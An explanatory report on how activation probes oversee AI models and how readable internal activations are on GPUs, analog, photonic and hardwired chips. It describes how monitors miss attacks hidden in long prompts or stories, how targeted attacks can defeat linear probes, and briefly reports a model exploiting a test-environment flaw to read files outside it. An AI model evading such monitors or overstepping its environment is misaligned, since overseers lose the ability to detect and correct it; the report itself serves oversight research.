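# Oversight of AI on chips whose internal activations are costly or impossible to read

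## Activations and the chips that compute them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, by computing a very large number of intermediate values called activations. Some methods for overseeing AI systems depend on reading activations. For example, a developer might train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the activations when a model is dealing with a harmful request, and then run the probe while people use the model. The probe can raise an alarm before the model finishes its answer.

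Oversight that relies on activations only works if software can read them. Software can do this on graphics processors (GPUs) and the other digital chips that run most AI today, because those chips store activations as ordinary digital values. Some newer chips save energy partly by not storing activations this way. Analog in-memory chips compute with electrical currents inside the memory that holds the model, photonic chips compute with light, and neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain. Readout, which means getting activations out of a chip in a form that other software can use, may be resource-intensive, inexact or impossible on these chips. How much oversight would lose without readout, and whether anyone should require chipmakers or buyers to ensure it, depends a good deal on what each chip computes and where the numbers go.

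### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A network consists of layers that run one after another. Each layer holds weights, numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards, whatever the input. Take a network with two layers and the input (1, 2). Suppose the weights of the two layers are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

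The first layer multiplies its input by its weights. The top row gives 1×1 − 1×2 = −1 and the bottom row gives 1×1 + 1×2 = 3. The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU, which leaves (0, 3). Without a step like this, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could. Last, the layer adds the result to its input, which gives (1, 2) + (0, 3) = (1, 5).

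The second layer does the same to (1, 5). Multiplication gives (3, −4), ReLU gives (3, 0), and the addition gives (4, 5). A final pair of weights, (2, −1), turns this into the output, 2×4 − 1×5 = 3.

All the numbers computed between the input and the output are activations, including short-lived ones such as the −4. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer while each layer adds something to it. In the example above, it began as (1, 2) and became (1, 5) and then (4, 5). With the input (2, 1) and the same weights, the stream runs (2, 1), (3, 4), (3, 4), because the second layer adds nothing, and the output is 2. The weights, which describe the model, are the same for both inputs, but the activations differ because they describe what the model is doing with one particular input.

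Most large language models are transformers, which follow this plan on a larger scale. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the standard layer as an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which resembles the toy layer above. Each block adds its result to the stream. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, has 28 layers and a stream of 3,584 numbers per token. Each layer contributes to later layers only through the stream, so the stream is the usual place to read activations.

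### Digital values, analog quantities and the converter between them

A digital chip stores the 5 in the example as a pattern of bits, 101, and holds each bit as a voltage that is clearly high or low. A small disturbance to the voltage doesn't change the bit, so a copy of a copy is still 5. Because a format has a limited number of bits, some numbers must be rounded. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recounts how Google arrived at BF16, a format now common in AI, by having its software keep only the 16 high-order bits of each 32-bit number, which preserved the range of values but reduced precision.

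An analog chip represents the 5 as a physical quantity, say five units of current. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) describes such processors as using the physical behaviour of devices and circuits directly, without a digital encoding. This makes arithmetic efficient. A component multiplies the voltage across it by its conductance to produce a current, and currents that meet on one wire add up. But a 2% disturbance turns 5 into 5.1, and nothing further along the circuit can restore the 5. Ordinary software also can't load a current from memory.

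An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) is a circuit that turns an analog quantity into a digital number. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple ADC in a prototype from IBM and Micron that multiplies inside flash memory. The current from a column of memory cells flows into one of two small capacitors, and a counter records how many times the capacitors fill and empty. The final count is the result. If the current would have filled 5.3 capacitors, the count is 5 and the leftover charge is a rounding error. The chip feeds in each input in several slices, so this error could recur with every slice. The engineers added a mode that keeps the leftover charge for the next slice, which reduced the error markedly.

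Converters take up space and energy. The IBM and Micron prototype has 2,048 of them, one for every column line in its four memory arrays. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) models an optical accelerator in which ADCs use 42% of the energy spent on attention. ADCs, digital-to-analog converters and the amplifiers that receive the signal together use 67%. These percentages are estimates for one design, based on published figures for its components. If the real shares are close to these, designers have a strong reason to convert as seldom as possible, and wherever they leave out a conversion, no digital activation exists.

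### The energy cost of moving data

The case for these chips starts with the energy that a conventional computer uses to move weights from memory to the processor, where the arithmetic happens. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, that derive from measurements by Antepara and colleagues. An arithmetic operation takes 0.52 picojoules, and moving one bit from the stacks of memory beside the processor takes 11.68 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 picojoules, while using it once takes one multiplication and one addition, or about 1 picojoule. For the eight weights in the two toy layers, fetching takes nearly 1,500 picojoules and arithmetic takes about 8.

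Other estimates give different energy figures but also show that reading from memory takes far more energy than computing. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists roughly 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules per bit read from memory, so reading one weight takes more than 250 times the energy of one operation.

Digital chips reduce the problem by using each number many times after fetching it. Google's TPU, a processor built for neural networks, passes data through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, and Jouppi puts the reuse at more than a hundredfold. A server can also group several users' requests into a batch and apply each weight to all of them at once. On the H100 figures, transport and arithmetic would be equally demanding at a batch of about 180.

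A language model generates one token at a time and reads its weights again for each one. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that memory limits the speed of this process. It reports that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Patel and Singh point out that batching doesn't reduce reads of the record of earlier tokens, which attention consults at every step, because each conversation has its own record.

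All three kinds of unconventional chip are designed to reduce this traffic. The flash prototype does its multiplications where the weights are stored. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026), a review, identifies the constant movement of weights and activations between separate memory and processor as the motive for photonic and neuromorphic designs. But Bilodeau (2025), in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, notes that, apart from a few custom devices, demonstrations of neuromorphic photonics have kept their memory and data converters off the chip.

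Whether a chip reduces the movement of weights or of activations matters for oversight. Weights are the same for every input, so a monitor loses no information when a chip keeps them in place. Monitoring becomes harder when the chip also reduces the movement of activation data by passing activations on as currents, light or spikes without ever storing them as digital values.

### How software on a GPU captures a layer's output

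The largest models still run on digital accelerators. Ma and Patterson name GPUs and TPUs as the popular data-centre chips for training and running models. In August 2026, Patel and Singh judged that neuromorphic and photonic computing were not yet ready for production at the scale of frontier models. The flash prototype of November 2026 holds 24 million weights, roughly a three-hundredth of the number in Qwen2.5-7B.

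Capturing activations on a GPU mostly means copying them. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a software library that represents each layer, and each block within a layer, as a module. A programmer can attach a function called a "forward hook" to any module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's output each time the module finishes. The hook copies the output because the GPU will soon reuse that memory. The program can then run a probe on the copy while it is still on the GPU, or send the copy to the host computer's main memory for storage.

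What a hook returns depends on which module it is attached to. In the toy network, a hook on the whole first layer returns the residual stream, (1, 5), while a hook on the part that computes the addition to the stream returns (0, 3). *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses one hook on the full layer and another on the attention block inside it.

Hugging Face's Transformers library offers a ready-made alternative, a setting called output_hidden_states that returns the stream after every layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that, for Qwen2 and Llama models, only the last entry has already gone through a final rescaling. Anyone who probes all the entries in the same way is therefore comparing different quantities.

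*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a paper on when a probe's score is good enough to trigger alarms, measured the delay from capturing activations in the simplest case, a single layer (number 14) of Qwen2.5-7B. With one request at a time, where a pass through the model takes about 26 milliseconds, the capture added no delay that the test could detect. With eight requests at a time, it added 0.067%. The captured data came to between 4 and 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe's own computation. The small delay is what one would expect if the GPU normally has to write the activation vector to memory anyway for the next layer to read.

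Capturing a wider set of activations is slow with ordinary PyTorch hooks. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared these hooks with their own tool, DMI-Lib, on models of 4 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary hooks interrupt the GPU, which otherwise replays a prerecorded sequence of operations without waiting for the host computer, and they typically hold up the computation until the copied activations have left the chip. DMI-Lib copies the activations into a reserved area of the GPU's own memory and moves them out in the background.

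| What the software captures | Method | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one request | Hook (Gao) | None resolvable |
| One layer, eight requests | Hook (Gao) | 0.067% |
| The stream after every layer, plus two final outputs | DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | 1.0–3.3% |
| Seven points in every layer | DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | 0.4–6.8% |
| Seven points in every layer | PyTorch hooks (Yu and colleagues) | 34.0–59.8% |
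| 325 points, including attention patterns, while processing prompts | DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | 575–726% |

The models and set-ups differ from row to row, so small differences mean little. The jump in the last row occurs because the model produces activations faster than the link to the host computer can carry them, and a larger buffer only postpones the stall. Saved activations also take up a lot of storage. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) recorded the stream at selected layers while models generated text. The saved files came to about 3 terabytes, and saving them slowed generation substantially.

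Even a GPU does not expose every intermediate value. Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, but fast implementations such as FlashAttention fuse the calculation into one operation that discards the scores after use without writing them to main GPU memory. A hook therefore cannot copy them. To see the scores, Yu and colleagues had to run the model with a different attention routine that writes them out.

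## What monitors and interpretability research need from activations

A hook returns a vector of numbers without any interpretation. The simplest way to turn the vector into an alarm is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w\cdot x + b$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant and *s* is the score. The probe raises an alarm if *s* exceeds a threshold. To find *w* and *b*, developers collect activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjust them until the harmful examples score higher. Training the probe doesn't change the monitored model.

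In the toy network, the stream after the first layer was (1, 5) for the input (1, 2) and (3, 4) for the input (2, 1). A probe with *w* = (−1, 1) and *b* = −2 scores these 2 and −1, so a threshold of zero flags only the first input. Many probes then apply a sigmoid, a function that maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. It turns 2 into 0.88 and −1 into 0.27, leaving their order unchanged.

### From token scores to one decision

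A probe scores every token, so developers need a pooling rule to combine the scores. Suppose a request's six tokens score −2, −1, 4, 3, −2 and −2, because the suspicious words are in the middle.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 0 |
| Last token | Final score only | −2 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over neighbouring tokens, here two | 3.5 |
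| Softmax | Average in which higher scores count exponentially more | 3.7 |
| Exponential moving average | Half the old average plus half the new score; keep the highest value | 2.25 |

An attention probe also learns a second list of weights, which determines how much each token counts. Pooling requires little from the hardware. The moving average, for example, needs only one stored number between tokens, plus the highest value so far. The main requirement is access to the vector *x* for every token.

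### Probes for high-stakes conversations and for Gemini

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They monitored Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, by reading the 8,192 numbers per token in its residual stream at layer 31 of 80. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. It also labelled the six test datasets, which differed substantially from the training data, and the team checked those labels against human judgements.

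The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probes averaged more than 0.91, about the same as language models of 8 to 12 billion weights working as monitors. Larger language models did better. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The probe made some crude errors. For example, it flagged a story about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

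How a probe pools its token scores matters more when prompts are long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training prompts were short, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request in a lot of code. If 500 tokens score 4 and the other 899,500 score −1, the mean is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 that harmless code would get. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

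| Error | Linear probe with mean | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04% on a combined error rate that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. When the team sent the least clear 8% of prompts to Flash, the error fell below that of either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the deployment.

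### Probes in production and their cost

Anthropic has published the most detail about probes on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score is high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it. In December 2025 the team ran the system in shadow mode, alongside real traffic, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

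By September 2026 Anthropic was using the same arrangement against cyberattacks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe on internal activations screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a trained language model. The probe and the language model together determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked request.

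A second language model is too expensive to run on everything if a probe can do the first pass. By the estimates of McKenzie and colleagues, their attention probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token and a monitor with 8 billion weights takes 16 billion, a million times as many. Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, at 377,000 operations, with a 4-billion-weight monitor at 8 billion. (They assume 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376 for the same model, which would raise the probe's figure to about 667,000 and leave the conclusion intact.)

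These ratios exclude the overhead of obtaining activations, because a GPU computes and stores them anyway. On a chip that must first convert each value, most of a probe's overhead could come from readout.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also allows a rough estimate of what an operator would lose without a probe, because the team first built a cascade of two text classifiers. That cascade used about eight times as much computing as the version with a probe. People hired to break the text-only cascade found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, and against the version with a probe they found 1 in 198,000. Those counts are too small to show which system is more robust. The paper reports that the full system with a probe adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, so the text-only cascade would add about 8%. A chip that halved the energy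 bill would therefore still be cheaper to run with text classifiers alone, provided they could do the same job.

Some evidence suggests that text classifiers can't quite replace activation probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

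A cascade can also use only activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts with a linear score and, only if that score is unclear, adds terms that multiply activations together. This design needs no second language model, but it depends completely on reading the activations.

### Four uses and what each demands

The table compares running a fixed probe to three other uses of activations, with Llama-3.3-70B as the example. Each layer of this model produces 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. All 80 layers together produce 1.3 megabytes per token.

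| Use | Layers | Data from a 4,000-token conversation | Must the user change activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | Usually one | 66 MB, which the system can discard at once | No |
| Incident investigation | Many | Up to 5.2 GB, stored or recomputed | No |
| Exploratory interpretability | One or more | 66 MB per layer, over a very large number of texts | No |
| Causal experiment | Any | Often small | Yes |

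A fixed probe seems the easiest demand for a chipmaker to meet because it may need only one readout point, though developers need wide access to activations to choose that point. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers before choosing layer 31. In their comparison, accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly, which suggests that a chip with its readout a few layers later would lose little accuracy. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and its performance fell as they removed layers. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor is tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model. After an update, developers may need fresh activations to retrain it.

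Incident investigators often have questions that nobody prepared for. During external testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, a partner observed the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. An investigator might want to know whether the model represented this as forbidden, but could not know beforehand which layer to examine. Saving the activations from every layer for every conversation is impractical at 1.3 megabytes per token. On digital hardware, investigators can instead save the text and run it through the model again. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed the exact tokens of earlier conversations and got nearly the same monitoring performance as with the internal state saved during the original run. Replay requires a machine that closely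 reproduces the original computation, which an analog chip with random noise may not do.

Exploratory interpretability tries to find out what a model represents without a fixed list of properties to look for. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction and try to name the concept. Training the autoencoder requires no labels, but it does require a lot of data. Activations for a billion tokens from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B would fill about 16 terabytes. Researchers can collect them from test runs instead of users' conversations, so they need to be readable on a research machine but not necessarily on every chip in service. It is uncertain how much sparse autoencoders would improve monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues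 decided against them because recent work had found them unreliable for such tasks, though they also mention a study on GPT-4o that tested probes, including autoencoder-based ones, and found that some of the probes outperformed prompting.

Causal experiments require write access to activations. In patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. The toy network outputs 3 for the input (1, 2) and 2 for the input (2, 1). If the researcher replaces the 5 in the first run's (1, 5) with the 4 from the other run, the second layer produces (3, 4) and the output becomes 2. Replacing the 1 with the 3 instead gives an output of 1. Changing only the second number therefore reproduces the other run's output, which the researcher could not have established by reading activations from one run.

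Steering works similarly, but adds a chosen vector to the stream. Oldfield, Im and colleagues used it to check that their monitor read internal states. They either added or subtracted a random vector in the stream of Qwen3-14B, and the monitor learned to report which they had done, although the text contained no clue. Laboratories also intervene in models before release. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments that inhibit internal representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested.

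Being able to read a property from activations does not guarantee being able to change it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering did not correct hallucinations (confident false statements) in any of the seven models tested.

### Why a good score can make a poor alarm

AUROC measures ranking over all pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but an operator has to choose one threshold and can tolerate few false alarms. If 10 of 100 harmless requests score higher than every harmful one and the other 90 score lower than every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.90. Yet a threshold that allows only five false alarms must lie above the scores of all the harmful requests, so it catches none of them.

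In one experiment that Gao reported in October 2026, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would carry it out in any of ten attempts. One version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. For two other versions, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample was two cases short of the planned minimum, and the experiment covered one layer of one small model, so the result doesn't show how often probes fail.

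Results were better on high-stakes inputs. A monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at the 5% threshold and 74% at the 10% threshold. Word features alone caught 38% and 67%. Adding activations helped more at the stricter 5% threshold, though the combined monitor still missed more than a third of cases there.

Setting a reliable threshold also requires data. If a developer uses the highest score among *n* harmless examples as the threshold, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases would exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. In an experiment with a web-browsing agent, Gao had 23 independent examples, too few to set any threshold with the required confidence. With agents, a monitor may also check one task many times, which increases the chance of a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm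 rate per check, ten independent checks would trigger an alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks.

Attackers can also adapt. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, but McKenzie and colleagues note that targeted attacks can defeat linear probes. These attacks often require access to the model's internals. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

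For some properties, activations may add little. *Detection Without Correction* found that the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe in every model above 410 million weights. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could flag a hallucination before the model produced any text. The evidence for using activations is more favourable for sabotage and deception. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes outperformed every text monitor given only the model's actions, though false positives may still hinder deployment.

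Oldfield, Im and colleagues tried to isolate how much monitors gain from the original run's activations. Their monitors had to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a tool result, had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used those activations, and others used the same model's activations on an altered version of the conversation, with new wording, new formatting or an added system prompt. In the main comparison, across four models, the original activations gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 higher than the best altered version. A simpler measure, the gap between the model's output scores for its two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96. A chip normally has to produce those scores anyway to choose the next token. The original activations gave a larger advantage on conversations where a light paraphrase changed what the model did.

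## What makes an activation readable

On a GPU, reading an activation with a hook looks like a single step, but it works only because several conditions hold at once. An activation is readable if:

1. it exists at an identifiable place in the machine;
2. something can convert it to a digital number;
3. the number is accurate enough for its intended use;
4. the number arrives in time for that use; and
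5. the overseer (whoever is checking the model) has permission to obtain it, along with any key or interface this takes.

How accurate a reading must be, and how soon it must arrive, depend on what the overseer will use it for. The toy probe in the previous section scored the stream (1, 5) at 2 and the stream (3, 4) at −1, and it raised an alarm above zero. An error of up to 0.4 in each number of the stream could shift each score by up to 0.8, and the probe would still flag only the first input. An error of up to 1.5 in each number could shift each score by up to 3, and the probe could get both inputs wrong. A reading that is good to within 0.4 is accurate enough for this probe, but not for a researcher who wants to reproduce the second layer's output exactly. A probe that blocks answers needs the reading before the user sees the answer, while an incident investigator can wait a week.

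### Costly, distorted, absent and withheld access

| Access | What is wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Costly | The overseer can get good numbers, but only by spending a lot of energy, time, storage or chip area | A bigger budget, or fewer readings |
| Distorted | Numbers arrive, but noise or rounding makes them too inaccurate for the use | Better converters, repeated readings or a more tolerant monitor |
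| Absent | The value never exists separately, or nothing can convert it | A different program or a different chip |
| Withheld | The machine could supply the number, but a contract, an interface or a missing key stops the overseer from getting it | A decision by whoever controls access |

The table has no separate row for lateness because it is usually a kind of cost. An operator can often delay the answer until the monitor has finished. If the system can't wait, a late value comes too late to block the answer but may still help an investigator.

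Each label applies to a particular quantity, use and overseer, not to a chip as a whole. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A contract that entitles an auditor to every activation can't supply values that are absent, and if the operator refuses to share values, a better converter won't help.

### Fused kernels

A GPU runs a model as a series of operations called kernels. According to *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced the fused attention method of that name, a kernel usually loads its inputs from main GPU memory (HBM) into small, fast memory on the processor, computes, and writes the output back. Fusion merges several kernels into one, which avoids "intermediate HBM reads/writes" (*AdaSplash-2*, 2026). In the toy network's second layer, a fused kernel would write only the (3, 0) that ReLU leaves, and you can't tell from the 0 whether the value before ReLU was −4 or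 −400.

Attention is the most important case. *A Case Study in CUDA Kernel Fusion* (2023) describes the standard version, in which the GPU writes the attention scores to main memory, reads them back, and turns them into weights that add up to 1. It then writes the weights to main memory and reads them back to take a weighted average of information from the tokens. FlashAttention avoids these writes by working through the tokens in blocks and keeping the blocks and running totals in on-chip memory, as *Sawtooth Wavefront Reordering* (2026) explains. Nvidia's A100 has about 21 MB of this memory, with 192 KB in each of 108 processing units. With an 8,000-token prompt, the scores from a single attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) would fill about 64 MB at 16 bits, so the GPU has to overwrite early scores before it has computed the late ones.

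Fused attention holds the raw scores briefly at a known place but never computes the final attention weights. Suppose a token gives two earlier tokens the unscaled weights 1 and 3, and those tokens carry the values 10 and 20. The standard version first divides the weights by their sum to get 0.25 and 0.75, then computes 0.25×10 + 0.75×20 = 17.5. The fused version computes 1×10 + 3×20 = 70 and divides by 4 at the end, which gives the same 17.5 without computing 0.25 or 0.75.

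*GatedFWA* (2025) describes FlashAttention as the default in current language-model software, so attention weights are normally absent even on GPUs. Because the software causes this rather than the chip, an overseer who controls the software can switch to a routine that writes the weights out, as Yu and colleagues did. Reading them is then costly rather than impossible. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an 8,000-token prompt produces about 33 billion attention weights, compared with 1 billion residual stream values.

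After kernel fusion, the residual stream is usually still written to memory because the next kernel reads it from there. A kernel that ran several layers without writing anything in between would leave no copy of the stream between those layers.

### Digital chips with fixed weights

Some chips have one model's weights built into their circuits and never load them. The startup Taalas makes one, the HC1, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the weights sit in mask ROM, a permanent memory written at the factory, and a single transistor stores four bits and multiplies by them. Building the chip for a new model requires changing two of its metal layers. Separate rewritable memory holds the record of earlier tokens and any fine-tuning.

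Ljubisa Bajic, a co-founder of Taalas, told The Next Platform that the company's chip design is "fully digital". Its activations are therefore bits, which circuits can copy without error and, unlike analog activations, read without an analog-to-digital converter (ADC).

Some activations also seem to reach circuits that customers can adjust. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* says that the HC1 supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning. An adapter multiplies a layer's input by its own weights and adds the result to the layer's output, so the layer's input has to reach circuits with changeable weights. A linear probe also multiplies activations by a list of weights, so similar circuits could perhaps run one. But Taalas keeps the chip's inner workings secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the HC1 has any route for exporting activations. The company offers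 the model as a chatbot and an API (an interface through which customers' programs send requests) and doesn't mention activations in either case.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) published a design from China for a chip of this kind in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They laid out and simulated a 16-chip system for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each weight takes one of 16 values, and the wiring carries each input to a region of the circuit reserved for its weight's value. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum by that value. If the inputs 3, 4 and 5 all have weight 2, the circuit computes 2×(3 + 4 + 5) = 24 without computing the separate products 6, 8 and 10.

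A monitor needs the residual stream rather than those products, and this design keeps the residual stream intact. After each attention block, every chip holds the full vector of 2,880 numbers, and an on-chip buffer stores activation vectors so that the feed-forward block can add its result to them. The vector is in a known place, in digital form and without analog noise, so a monitor would need only a route out of the chip and permission to use that route.

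*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a chip that would be harder to read, with no memory hierarchy and data flowing through a long pipeline of hardwired constants. Each activation would briefly occupy a known stage of the pipeline, but software would have no memory address to copy it from. Readout is straightforward if the designers run an output wire from the right stage. Without that wire, no software update can make the activation readable on the finished chip, whereas on a GPU one could.

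A chip's speed can also make its digital activations hard to use. Bajic gives the HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for each user. In Gao's test, a GPU took 26 milliseconds for one pass through Qwen2.5-7B, and the HC1 would write about 440 tokens in that time. A monitor that needed such a pass would have to delay the answer or let several paragraphs through unchecked. A linear probe needs far less computation, but it helps only if the activations leave the chip about as fast as the tokens do.

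Larger models may be easier to read on this kind of hardware than small ones. Taalas plans to split large models across several cards, each running some of the layers, and to connect the cards through PCI Express, the standard connection inside servers. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, takes about 35 cards. The residual stream would then cross PCI Express roughly every two layers, and an operator might be able to copy it there.

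Fixed-weight chips are still at an early stage, and Taalas calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator. But AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to combine the technology with its own GPUs.

### Encrypted memory and cloud customers

Some processors encrypt data before writing it to memory outside the chip and decrypt it when they read it back. A technician who copies that memory gets scrambled bits. The activations are still digital and exact, and software running inside the protected environment can attach a hook to read them as usual. Encryption, rather than a contract, prevents everyone else from reading them.

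Incident investigators may be unable to recover activations from a saved copy of encrypted memory. If the processor generates the encryption key itself and loses it on a restart, no one can decrypt the copy, not even the operator. An operator who wants a record of activations therefore has to export them from inside the protected environment while the key still exists.

A cloud customer who rents a whole GPU and runs an open model on it can freely attach hooks to read the model's activations. A customer who sends requests to the same model through an API normally gets back only text and sometimes output token probabilities. The provider's GPU computes the same activations in both cases, but the API provider withholds them from the customer while keeping its own access.

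Providers have some good reasons to withhold activations. A server often processes several customers' requests in one batch, so unrestricted access to GPU memory would expose other people's conversations. A provider could avoid this by exporting only the activations from the customer's own request. Activations could also help an attacker defeat a probe, and this risk is harder to address because the targeted attacks that McKenzie and colleagues mention often require access to the model's internals.

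A customer who gets only text from an API can't tell whether the provider is withholding activations held in a GPU's memory or using a chip that never exposes any. To find out, the customer needs documentation from the provider or a chance to inspect the system.

### How much data a readout involves

A rough calculation shows how large a readout is compared with the work of an analog in-memory chip. The arithmetic is original to this report and assumes a hypothetical chip. Take a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which is about the shape of Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the stream after every layer gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values per token, or 131 kB at 8 bits each. Reading it after only one layer gives about 4 kB per token.

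If the chip stores its weights in arrays with 512 rows, one weight to a cell, each conversion of a column's total current covers 512 weights. Digitising every column for 8 billion weights therefore takes about 15.6 million conversions per token.

| Quantity | Values per token | Share of 15.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after one layer | 4,096 | 0.03% |
| Stream after all 32 layers | 131,072 | 0.84% |
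| Every column total | 15.6 million | 100% |

The chip must combine column totals to produce the activations that a probe reads. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs spans eight arrays of 512 rows, so the chip has to add eight totals to get one output. If it does this digitally, and also adds the output to the stream digitally, the stream already exists as ordinary numbers. Reading it requires copying those numbers but no new conversions.

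A chip that passes analog signals from layer to layer would have to add conversions for the monitor, up to 131,072 per token. Even if the design had avoided all 15.6 million conversions, monitoring would add back less than 1% of them. By this count, reading every layer seems to add little overhead, and reading only one a negligible amount.

The share of conversions needed to read activations depends on the size of the arrays. *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design* (Andrulis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers designs that add up between 128 and 8,192 values per conversion. With 128-row arrays, the example model needs 62.5 million conversions per token, and reading every layer amounts to 0.2% of them. With 2,048 rows, it needs 3.9 million, and the share rises to 3.4%. Chips that spread a weight over several columns, or convert separately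 for each slice of an input, need more conversions, so the share would be lower. These percentages count all conversions equally, but a monitor may need more precise ones, which take more energy.

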